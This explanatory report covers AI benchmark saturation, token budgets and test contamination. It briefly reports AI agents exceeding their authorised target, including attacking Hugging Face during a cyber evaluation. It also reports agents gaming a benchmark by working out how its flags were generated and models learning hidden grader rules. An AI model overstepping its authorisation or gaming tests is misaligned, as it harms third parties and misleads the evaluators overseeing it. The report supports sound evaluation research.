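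Astra may not be the only model that can score near the maximum with a better harness. *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, from Strands Agents, claims a score of 99.95% for Opus 5 with Strands Agents' own harness. The claim promotes a product, and Chollet's distinction might exclude the result. If the score is right, though, the benchmark can no longer distinguish two models when both have better harnesses, even though they are more than thirty points apart with the standard one.

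ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which is a good way to keep the test informative about differences between models. But a malicious user could give a model a better harness, so the scores may give false reassurance about each model.

The builders also misjudged which part of their test would stay hard. They had expected models to need more actions than people even when they won, but with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

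### Safety tests at their ceiling

Tests of dangerous capabilities have reached the same point. METR, a research non-profit, estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

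METR needs tasks on both sides of that crossing point to locate it. On 8 May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. If a model passes nearly all the tasks, its horizon lies beyond their range, and METR can estimate it only by extrapolating the fitted curve. Longer tasks are expensive to add because a skilled professional needs two working days for a single attempt at a 16-hour task.

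The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the same problem with its suite of self-contained cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the longest task would take an expert 12 hours and that only six would take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same for five, and for the sixth once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

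Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate time horizons. As with ARC-AGI-3, the evaluators restrict the models so that they can still compare them over time, and AISI acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. This is reasonable for studying the speed of progress, but a low score obtained this way is poor evidence that a model is safe.

Gekker and colleagues advise builders to estimate how long a suite will remain useful, and time horizons allow a rough calculation. If the best model's horizon is one hour and the suite's longest tasks take 16 hours, the horizon can double four times before it reaches them. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, which would give the suite 32 months. Its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months shortens that to about 19, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even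 the faster trend. The suite would become unreliable somewhat before the end of that period, as METR's did, because few of its tasks would still be hard.

AISI has also built harder tests called cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must complete a long chain of steps after gaining initial access. The Last Ones has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Counting steps showed which models were getting closer even before any had finished the range.

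The count can also help explain a failure. Claude Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, a range that involves industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before them, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A newer version of the same model later finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. An evaluator reassured by the first result would have been wrong within weeks, and there was no new model release to prompt another test.

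The Last Ones is now losing its usefulness too. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete it. AISI had predicted that ranges without defences would stop distinguishing between the strongest models, and is developing ranges with active monitoring and incident response, which should be harder and more realistic. The existing ranges have no active defenders, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

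A model can saturate one cyber test without saturating others. In figures that Willison, a software developer, collected from Astra's launch, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from Sol's 78.5%, but 42.4% on ExploitGym, up from Sol's 30.3%. An evaluator who looked only at ExploitBench could not tell whether the next model was more dangerous than Astra. ExploitGym's lower score isn't reassuring by itself, because a 42% success rate may already be above the threshold that matters.

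A propensity test can saturate when models reach the safest possible score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test the company built after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards of its public version, and Astra did so 0% of the time. This is a large improvement, but a score of zero in a limited number of attempts does not rule out a low rate. A later model could also score zero and still behave worse than Astra in situations the test doesn't cover.

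A developer that runs out of hard tests has to assess its model some other way. When Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of many of Anthropic's concrete tests, the company fell back on an overall judgement. People outside the company can check a test score more easily than such a judgement, so saturation makes it harder to hold a developer to its result.

### Ways of stating difficulty

To plan ahead for saturation, builders need to know how difficult a task is before models can solve it. METR and AISI measure difficulty by how long tasks take people, a scale that does not change as models improve. METR pays professionals with about five years of experience to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It thinks these times are probably too long because the contractors lack the background knowledge of someone who does the work every day. Leaving out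 failed attempts may make the times too short on tasks that many people cannot finish. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The six longest tasks have few human baselines.

Even an accurate measure of how long a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard a model will find it. Tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours are close together on METR's scale, but GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

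Capture-the-flag contests, where teams search for text hidden in a vulnerable system, offer a cheaper measure of difficulty. Organisers can record how long the first team takes to solve each challenge. Gekker and colleagues cite a benchmark in which this first-solve time was a good indicator of difficulty. They doubt that the result generalizes, because in the cryptography challenges mentioned earlier, most of the time goes to a computer's search. First-solve times also depend on who entered the contest, so an hour in a student competition may not indicate the same difficulty as an hour in a professional one.

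Experts can rate a task's difficulty without paid attempts or contest records, but NIST's result for the labels on science questions, described earlier, counts against such ratings. Other results are more favourable. AISI grades its tasks from non-expert to expert level, and two years before its report on Claude Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete the beginner tasks. No model completed an expert-level task until April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them a year later. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the three lower tiers and 38% on Tier 4. Expert ratings may separate widely spaced levels, such as beginner and expert, but fail to make the finer distinctions between neighbouring levels that a safety threshold usually requires.

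The remaining option is to measure how often models fail. Only this measure is directly about models, but it cannot rank tasks that no model has solved. Before GPT-5.2 Pro's record run, models had together solved 13 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved four of the other 35, and the earlier failures could not have shown which four. A single run is also noisy. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems in total.

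Builders can make a task harder for models without making it require more skill. Gekker and colleagues suggest adding misleading details, such as variable names in a program that refer to an unrelated encryption standard, which can greatly reduce a model's success and so delay saturation. But some of the failures then reflect confusion rather than a lack of the dangerous ability, and a malicious user could rename the variables. A builder who uses this method should check how the model performs without the misleading details before treating a failure as reassuring.

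### What a model can do with a larger budget

None of these measures fixes a task's difficulty for a model, because the model's chance of success also depends on how much computation it may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* varied the token budget in several kinds of test. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's own cyber tasks required a budget of at least 10 million tokens. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million.

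A tight token budget affects longer tasks most. Across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's cyber tasks, the minimum number of tokens any agent used to succeed rose with the time the task takes a person, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. This means that a task that takes a person twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. Tasks vary considerably around this trend, but it implies that a fixed budget will run out first on the longer tasks, which are supposed to keep the test difficult. An evaluator could then mistake a lack of tokens for a lack of ability and conclude that the test was still hard enough to measure further improvement.

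The effect is large enough to reverse a safety decision. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards once a model can complete eight-hour cyber tasks 80% of the time. AISI estimates that the strongest models can complete tasks of about 2 hours at that rate with 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of about 14 hours with 50 million. The same model would be well below or well above the threshold, depending on the token budget. The 14-hour figure is uncertain, since the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, according to AISI's earlier report.

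Token budgets also affect how fast models appear to improve, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A builder who estimates a suite's lifetime from low-budget scores will therefore overestimate it. Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

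AISI recommends reporting performance as a curve plotted against budget, and increasing the budget until the curve levels off. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. On The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when AISI stopped at 100 million tokens.

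## Experiments on contamination: how much leaked items raise scores, and how leaks are detected

A model's score can rise without any gain in ability if the test items and their answers were in its training data. Suppose that a share c of the items has leaked, that the model answers all of those correctly, and that it would succeed on a share p of items it had never seen. Its score is then

c + (1 − c)p

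If a fifth of the items have leaked (c = 0.2) and the model answers all of those correctly, a model with a true success rate of 0.40 scores 0.52. A developer with a danger threshold of 0.50 would wrongly conclude that the model had crossed it.

The leak adds c(1 − p) to the score, or 0.12 in this example. A model with a true success rate of 0.90 would gain only 0.02 from the same leak, because it could already solve most of the leaked items. Leaks therefore raise the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones.

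Models don't always get a leaked item right. If a share c of the items leaks, and the model's success rate on those items is r instead of p, the leak adds c(r − p) to the score, which may be close to zero. Finding a test item in the training data therefore does not by itself show that a score is wrong. To estimate how much difference exposure makes, researchers have leaked items on purpose, written new items to match a public test, and altered the public items.

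### Leaks can make a model look more dangerous or safer

On a capability test, leaked items make a model look more dangerous than it is, which can cause a false alarm. An evaluator who knows about the leak can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real ability as memorization.

On a propensity test, by contrast, contamination makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model answers honestly in 60% of situations, and its developer has trained it on half the items of a published honesty test. If it learned those items perfectly, it scores 80%. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because published refusal and honesty tests are also convenient material for safety training.

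*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) compared models that had seen XSTest during training with versions that had not. XSTest checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. The models were trained with circuit breakers, a method that interrupts a model when it starts to produce harmful text. Without XSTest in the training data, the Llama version complied with slightly fewer of the test's requests, and the Mistral version complied with far fewer because it had learned to output gibberish as a defence. The leak had hidden most of the drop in compliance that circuit breakers caused in the Mistral model. This is one of the few contamination experiments on a safety test. Most of the others use tests of mathematics, coding or translation.

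### Leaking items on purpose

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, used a strong language model to reword the items of three public tests, then trained small models on the reworded versions. Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. CodeLlama, a coding model of the same size, rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on the Python problems of HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%. Llama 2 still reached 80.9% on MMLU when it was trained on a Chinese translation of the test.

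The retrained models had extreme exposure to the test, going through the reworded version of MMLU sixteen times. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the original models saw five worked examples before each question and the retrained ones saw none. The experiment shows how far a leak can raise a score, but not the effect of a typical leak.

Lighter contamination raised scores less. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5%, while one trained on about 13,700 examples, including three copies of each of six whole benchmarks, averaged 53.3%. On the 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics contest, the contaminated version scored 40.0% and the clean one 21.7%, but the two tied on another contest. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples,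 averaged 61.2%, so an average of 53% alone is not enough to tell whether a model trained on leaked items or on more clean data.

Both experiments added the leak late, after the model had learned most of what it knew. Accidental leaks often happen in pre-training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text and test items are a tiny part of it. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, recreated this situation with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. They first searched their training text for the translation tests they planned to use, and removed the roughly 10% of test examples they found there from the tests. They then trained a clean model and continued training from versions saved at different stages, with test examples mixed in. In 42 such runs for each model size, they varied the form of the leak, its timing and the number of copies of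 each test example.

When test sentences leaked together with their translations, the larger model gained up to 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. The smaller model gained at most about 9. Kocyigit and colleagues also tested the models on the following year's sentences, which had not leaked, to check that they hadn't simply become better translators. Scores rose by up to 26 points more on the leaked tests than on the clean ones.

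Leaking only the original sentences, or only the translations, had no consistent effect. If the same is true of other tests, leaking the questions alone is much less of a problem than leaking them with their answers. The effect of early leaks faded. In one German-to-English test with a hundred copies of each example, the score peaked at about 70 points and fell to about 40 after some 100,000 further training steps. Leaks spread evenly through training had the largest lasting effect, and the researchers think accidental leaks usually happen this way. They ran each condition only once and caution that the effect of model size may not continue beyond 8 billion parameters.

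Comparing leaked items with others from the same test can mislead, because the leaked ones may be easier or better known. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoided this problem by controlling which items leaked. Singh used 2,048 new groups of database and Python tasks. Each task offered four possible values, and the right one depended on a private fact that the model could not work out. For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights), one on the private facts for half the tasks and the other on the facts for the remaining half. Every task could therefore be scored both with and without exposure to its private fact.

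Unexposed models were right about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing. Exposure raised this by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. The gain was almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks, and was 2.8 to 5.6 points after changes to the database layout or programming interface.

These gains are small for facts that appeared 64 times in the training data, 32 times in each of two formats. A model that remembered every fact would have gained 75 points, so the models behaved as if they remembered between 4% and 14% of them. The exact figures depend on settings such as how strongly the adapters influenced the model, and they aren't estimates for real leaks. But they show that exposure can reliably change a score even when r is far below 1.

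### Writing a twin of a public test

Outsiders can compare a company's model's score on a public test with its score on new items of the same difficulty, even though they cannot add leaked items to its training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K. People wrote 2,108 new problems without help from language models, and 1,205 remained after several rounds of checking and matching. The researchers named this set GSM1k and kept it private at first.

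The comparison is valid only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones, so the researchers checked this in three ways. People shown one new problem among four old ones picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in fifteen minutes. Two language models that predate GSM8K's publication, and so could not have been trained on it, did about equally well on both sets.

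Later models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower on them at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop. Even the affected models had learned some arithmetic, since Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong models may have learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen them, or that their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully. They lean towards the first explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. But GSM8K was also nearly saturated, with the best models scoring over 95%, and a model with a true success rate of 95% can gain at most five points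 by memorizing the whole test. A small gap on an easy test is therefore weak evidence of how much a leak would raise the same model's score on a hard one.

The gap also has causes other than leaked items. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text, a rough sign of having seen it, tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, one of the models with the largest gaps, assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers trained it with a second model that graded steps of reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this grader passed on information about the solutions. Developers may also collect training data that resembles a benchmark, or release whichever version of a model scores best on it. All of these inflate the public score, but removing copies of the test from the training data would fix only some of them.

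Epoch AI applied similar reasoning to much newer models in its FrontierMath comparison, described earlier. Two OpenAI models did no better on problems whose solutions the company held than on problems it had never received.

### Altering the items

Changing existing items takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made fifty versions of each by changing names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was in the upper part of the range of scores on the fifty altered sets. The drop from the original to the altered questions was noticeable for models such as Gemma2-9B and negligible for GPT-4o. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

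If each model were equally likely to do better or worse on the originals, the chance of 21 or more out of 25 doing better would be less than 1 in 2,000. But the models' results were not independent, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If the originals had slightly easier numbers than the altered versions, most models would do better on them without any leak. The researchers reduced this risk by choosing number ranges close to the originals, but unlike Zhang and colleagues, they didn't test people on both sets to compare their difficulty.

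Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasize how much scores varied between altered sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B. This variation is not a sign of contamination, because chance alone could easily produce a 12-point difference between the best and worst of fifty sets. A model that solves 80% of such questions has a standard error of 4 points on a set of 100.

GSM-Symbolic also tests models on questions with an irrelevant detail added, such as that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five kiwis, and accuracy fell by as much as 65%. This result is even less relevant to leaks than the paper's others, because the distraction makes a question harder and a model that had never seen the original could also do worse. Showing models eight solved versions of the same question generally did not restore their performance, which suggests that distraction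 was the main problem.

MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, has since applied this design to coding agents. It changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 existing software tasks and updates the solutions and graders to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison on recent models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are larger than those on GSM1k. They are consistent with the models having adapted to the familiar tasks, but the altered tasks may also be harder. Testing a group of people, or a model from before the original tasks were published, on both versions could help check whether they are, as in the GSM1k study.

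### How evaluators detect a leak

A developer can search its training data for the test items, usually by looking for long stretches of identical text. For GPT-3, OpenAI counted any shared run of 13 words as contamination, and for GPT-4, any shared run of 50 characters.

Searching for runs of identical words finds copies but misses reworded items. Yang and colleagues tested several detection methods on 100 pairs, each with an MMLU item and its reworded version, and on 100 random pairs. A search for runs of ten identical words found none of the reworded items. It can also raise false alarms because unrelated questions may share a long list of answers such as "True, True" and "False, False". Software that compares meanings did better, but no single similarity cut-off worked for every subject, and some versions failed completely on translations.

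The most reliable method found the training passages most similar to a test item, then used a strong language model to check whether any of them was the same item. It found reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a training set that an OpenAI model had written. A developer can therefore contaminate a model without copying the test, by training it on another model's output. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies reworded and translated items as direct contamination, since keeping the original test private would have prevented the leak.

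All these searches require access to the training data, which outsiders don't have for closed models. Outsiders can instead give the model the first half of an item and check whether it reproduces the second half word for word. Yang and colleagues point out that this test can give a false alarm when a sentence is predictable enough for a model to complete without having seen it, and that it misses leaks when the model learned a reworded version of the item.

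*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a stricter version of this test. The researchers gave four public base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, a few solved examples and a question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some models wrote out other items from the same benchmark, with the correct answers, although no part of those items was in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval's problems with their reference solutions, including a misspelling ("examble"). It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 35% of GPQA's main set. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and nothing from the other two.

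An exact copy of a long and unusual item is very strong evidence of a leak, but finding few copies doesn't rule one out. ERNIE reproduced only 6% of HumanEval+, which has the same problems as HumanEval but revised solutions, because an item counted only if the whole reference solution matched. Even this strict rule gave doubtful matches on WinoGrande, where items come in nearly identical pairs and a model can construct one from the other. Testing for exact copies is also hard with closed models, because the public can usually access them only after assistant training.

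ERNIE wrote many of the items in their published order. In 2023, Oren, Meister and colleagues proposed a statistical test that looks for this kind of memory without having the model write anything. If the order of a test's items is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the test should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than shuffled ones. The evaluator therefore measures the probability the model assigns to the whole test in the published order and in many random orders. Without exposure, the published order would be more probable than all of 99 random orders only 1 time in 100.

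This test's strength is its known rate of false alarms. However, the evaluator needs the probabilities the model assigns to a text the evaluator supplies, and many companies don't provide them. It can also miss a leak if the items were shuffled or scattered before training, and it doesn't work if the published order follows some pattern, such as increasing difficulty.

Evaluators can also test closed models for contamination by comparing scores on items published before and after the training data ends. If a model solves 70% of the coding problems from the months before this cutoff and 50% of those from the months after, it may have memorized some of the earlier ones. The later problems could also be harder, so the evaluator should check whether people, or a model with a different cutoff, show the same drop. Soon after a model's release, there are often too few later items for a precise comparison.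 With 50 items from each period and success rates near 50%, the difference has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

This method also depends on the developer stating the correct training cutoff, including for any later training. Angulo and colleagues add that a newly written item can still be about material in the model's training data. For example, a model might seem to predict which gene causes a disease when its training data included the discovery.

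Benchmarks can also leak through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. If the tasks come from a benchmark with a hidden grader, the model can learn the grader's rules from the rewards without ever reading them, so a search for matching text would find nothing. Singh also cites evidence that later training can weaken the signals used to detect earlier leaks, and mentions new detectors made for reinforcement learning.

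Researchers can look for such leaks by checking whether a model's output includes rules that nobody gave it. Schaeffer and Räuker did this with Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. They report in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* that Kimi K3.1 stated hidden grading rules in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, Kimi K3.1 kept following the original rule.

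*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment and got a lower figure. Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated possible hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. When the models were prompted to list their instructions, the figures were 34 and 6 out of 66. On one task, which asked for music in the style of a Bach chorale, Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed all four vocal ranges in the hidden grader.

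Some of these may be good guesses, since composers have conventional ranges for each voice. The older model's results give a rough idea of how often guessing works, but a newer model may also be better at guessing. Guessing is a weaker explanation for why the newer model kept following a rule that the task contradicts. Neither result shows when in training the model learned the rules.

A transcript can also reveal a leak. In tests of agents on capture-the-flag challenges, Abramovich and colleagues describe a model that produced a file's contents without opening the file. An evaluator can compare the model's version with the real file. If they differ, the model made the contents up. If a long, unpredictable passage matches and the model had no other way to obtain it, the passage probably came from its training data. Capture-the-flag challenges are vulnerable to this because organisers and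 players often publish files and solutions after a contest. The grader may also check only a short piece of hidden text, so a model that has memorised the text can earn full marks without any hacking.

None of these methods can rule out that a closed model has seen a test, so Angulo and colleagues recommend that reports accept "unknown" as an answer about contamination.

### When a leak changes little

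Even extensive leaks may raise a score only modestly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks after marking as wrong every item the model had reproduced. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last among the four models. This calculation assumes that the model could not have solved any of those items without the leak, so it may overstate the effect.

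The published figures also allow a different comparison, between ERNIE's success on the items it reproduced and on the rest:

| Test | Items reproduced | Score | Score with those marked wrong | Success on reproduced items | Success on other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | 92% | 86% |

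ERNIE did almost as well on the items it did not reproduce. If those results reflect its true ability, the leak added about 5 points to its GSM8K score, although marking the reproduced items wrong removes 74. However, the leak may have been larger than the researchers could detect, in which case the other items are no guide to the model's ability. HumanEval had only six items that ERNIE did not reproduce. Testing ERNIE on new items of the same difficulty would settle the matter. Until then, 17.2 is best treated as a pessimistic lower estimate of its GSM8K score without the leak.

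Other findings also suggest that not every leak is serious. The developers of the Llemma models found a few GSM8K examples in their own training data, but the models' scores hardly dropped when Zhang and colleagues tested them on new problems. In the translation experiments, including a hundred copies of each test example in the training data had no measurable effect for Yoruba, Wolof and Achinese, which were otherwise absent from that data. A model apparently needs some ability at a task before it can benefit from a leak.

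These results are less reassuring for safety tests. A model that solves 95% of grade-school problems gains only one point if a fifth of them leak, but the same leak could add 18 points on expert cyber tasks where a model's true success rate is 10%. The translation result suggests that a leaked solution might not help a model that is too weak to carry it out, but this limit doesn't apply when the correct answer is a short string.

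Tests of refusal and honesty have even less protection against leaks. A strong model may solve a leaked mathematics problem through real ability, but greater ability does not make it more honest. Evaluators who doubt a published honesty score could follow GSM1k and write new situations that people judge equally tempting. If the model is much less honest in those, its developer has probably trained it to do well on the published test.

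## Keeping test items out of training data: what each safeguard stops

Evaluators often cannot tell whether a closed model has seen their test, so they try to prevent leaks. The obvious precaution is a private test set, whose items are kept secret. Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types by the safeguards that fail to stop it, and they claim that a private test set stops only the first type.

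### Five ways for an answer to reach a model

The classification depends first on when the model gets the information that gives away an answer. If the model gets it during the test, the contamination is *acquired*. If the model gets it during training, the type depends on what the information is about: the item itself (*direct*), the source the writer used (*derivative*), a later event that settled the answer (*temporal*), or the general pattern of such items (*distributional*).

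Suppose a team writes questions from published biology papers to test whether a model can predict the results of experiments. The team keeps the questions and answers private. Each type of contamination would look like this:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct | Someone posts the questions and answers online, and a developer's web crawler collects them. |
| Derivative | The model has read the paper that reports the result. |
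| Temporal | A question from 2024 asks whether a vaccine candidate will work, and the training data includes the 2025 trial. |
| Distributional | The model has practised on thousands of similar questions and learned that the most-studied gene is usually the answer. |
| Acquired | The model searches the web during the test and opens the paper. |

Keeping the questions secret prevents direct contamination, as long as nobody leaks them. It does not prevent derivative contamination, because the source papers are public and the model may have read them before the team wrote the questions. Angulo and colleagues consider such a test contaminated from the moment it is created. They think the problem is common in medicine, law and cybersecurity, where test writers rely on answers that are already publicly documented.

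The claim is slightly too strong for the last two types, distributional and acquired contamination. Secrecy makes both less likely, although it does not rule out either. A developer that has never seen the questions cannot produce thousands of close imitations of them for training, and a model that searches the web will find the papers but not the answer key.

Derivative contamination also doesn't always matter. Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination only when it lets a model earn the score without the ability the test claims to measure. If the biology test is supposed to measure prediction, a remembered result inflates the score. But if the threat is a novice who needs somebody to explain published laboratory methods, a model that remembers the papers is what the evaluators are worried about, and dismissing its score as contaminated would give false reassurance.

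*LiveClin* (2026), a medical benchmark, comes close to the imagined test. Besides its public questions, it has two private sets of 140 questions each, which physicians and AI systems wrote together from case reports published in July and August 2025. A model whose training data ends in June 2025 should not have read those reports, but one with a later cutoff may have, even if the questions are still secret. A private test written from papers therefore loses some of its protection as models train on newer text. The builders plan to update the private leaderboard every month.

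Some builders compare scores on the public and private parts of a test. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, estimated the ability of 47 model configurations separately on each part. The two estimates correlated at about 0.97, and the typical gap between them was well below the margin of error. No model did notably better on the public part, which is good evidence that publication hadn't distorted the comparison between models. This check would miss derivative contamination, because a model that had read the sources of both parts would do better on both.

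### Publishing items without feeding them to models

Private items are hard for other researchers to use, so some builders publish their items with a precaution against training on them. One such precaution is a canary string, a unique run of random characters that the builder puts in every file of the test. A developer can search its training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. The string also helps detect contamination, since a model that can complete it was almost certainly trained on text that contains it.

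A canary string works only if developers search their training data for it and the string stays with the test items. If a user copies a question into a forum post without the string, the filter misses the post. Translations and reworded versions usually lose the string too. A model that can recite the string may have learned it from a page about canary strings, without seeing any of the items.

Encryption does not depend on developers in the same way. The builder publishes a scrambled file with its password, so a researcher can open it but an ordinary web crawler collects only meaningless characters. Angulo and colleagues recommend combining encryption with a licence that forbids redistributing the contents, though a single user who posts the unscrambled file can still undo the protection. Gated release requires researchers to request access, so the builder at least knows who has the items,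 but someone with access can still leak them.

A builder can also publish the questions and withhold the answers. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) treats this as a separate category between fully public and private tests. The translation experiments described earlier give some support for withholding answers, because leaking only one side of each sentence pair had no consistent effect on scores. But anyone who can solve the questions can write a new answer key, and a strong model can do so for many tests.

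All these precautions are meant to prevent direct contamination. They don't remove the biology papers from the training data or stop a model that can search the web from finding the answers.

### Writing items that memory cannot answer

Builders can instead write items that a model could not answer from memory even if it had read everything available. They usually do this by writing the items after the model's training cutoff. The subject matter also has to be new, so Angulo and colleagues recommend building items only from questions that were still unresolved at the cutoff.

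*SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell good research ideas from bad ones, takes its proposals from submissions to a machine learning conference. Because the submissions and reviews are public, the paper includes a separate analysis of the 2026 submissions, using models whose training cutoffs, where documented, were before September 2025. The paper describes this as reducing the risk of contamination and does not call the benchmark contamination-free.

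Comparing scores on older and newer items can reveal contamination only if the model could have seen the older items in training. *ResearchBench* (2025) builds scientific discovery tasks from papers published in 2024. It repeated the tests with only the papers from after July 2024, got very similar scores, and concluded that its method avoids contamination. But GPT-4o and the Llama models in the study had training cutoffs in 2023. If those dates are right, all the papers were new to these models, and we would expect similar scores whether or not seeing a paper in training helps. The comparison is more informative for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had a June 2024 cutoff and could have seen papers from the first half of the year.

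A drop in scores after the cutoff isn't conclusive either. Angulo and colleagues cite evidence that reformatting the questions can create or remove such a drop. Fresh items also need constant replacement, and they don't protect against a model that finds the answers during the test.

A test made of unsolved problems doesn't need a secret answer key. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of math problems that have resisted serious attempts to solve them. Epoch AI includes a problem only if a computer can check a proposed solution, so evaluators can grade an answer that nobody knew in advance. A solution might still exist in a forgotten paper, as with the 2011 preprint that apparently helped GPT-5.4 Pro. The problems are also so hard that a model's failure to solve them is only weak evidence about whether it is dangerous.

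### Templates and combined sources

Another way to get new items is to generate them. A template might fix the structure of a network attack and fill in new addresses, passwords and file names for every run. A model that has memorised the password from one version can't use it in the next. But the model may learn the template, especially if it has trained on thousands of versions. Gekker and colleagues warn that models may be able to "deconstruct" the randomisation, which means working out the rule behind the changing details.

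OpenAI's agents did something like this in July 2026, in the cybersecurity evaluation during which they attacked Hugging Face. They had to break into programs and retrieve a hidden text, or flag, as proof. According to Angulo and colleagues, the agents figured out within hours how the benchmark generates its flags, and could then produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. OpenAI has said that the method can be worked out from the benchmark's published code.

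Angulo and colleagues also recommend that builders publish the procedure for generating items instead of a fixed set. Publication lets other researchers produce new versions and check the work. This case complicates the recommendation because publication also makes the rule available to models. A builder can keep both benefits without revealing the answers by publishing the program and keeping secret the random numbers that determine them.

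Templates can also help measure distributional contamination, by comparing original and altered items as described earlier. Angulo and colleagues ask evaluators to choose the alterations before scoring and to report both scores with error bars. They treat a larger gap between the scores than chance would explain as evidence, but not proof, that the model relied on a familiar pattern. They also recommend including wrong answers that fit the usual pattern and conflict only with the evidence in the question. In the biology test, the most-studied gene could be one such answer.

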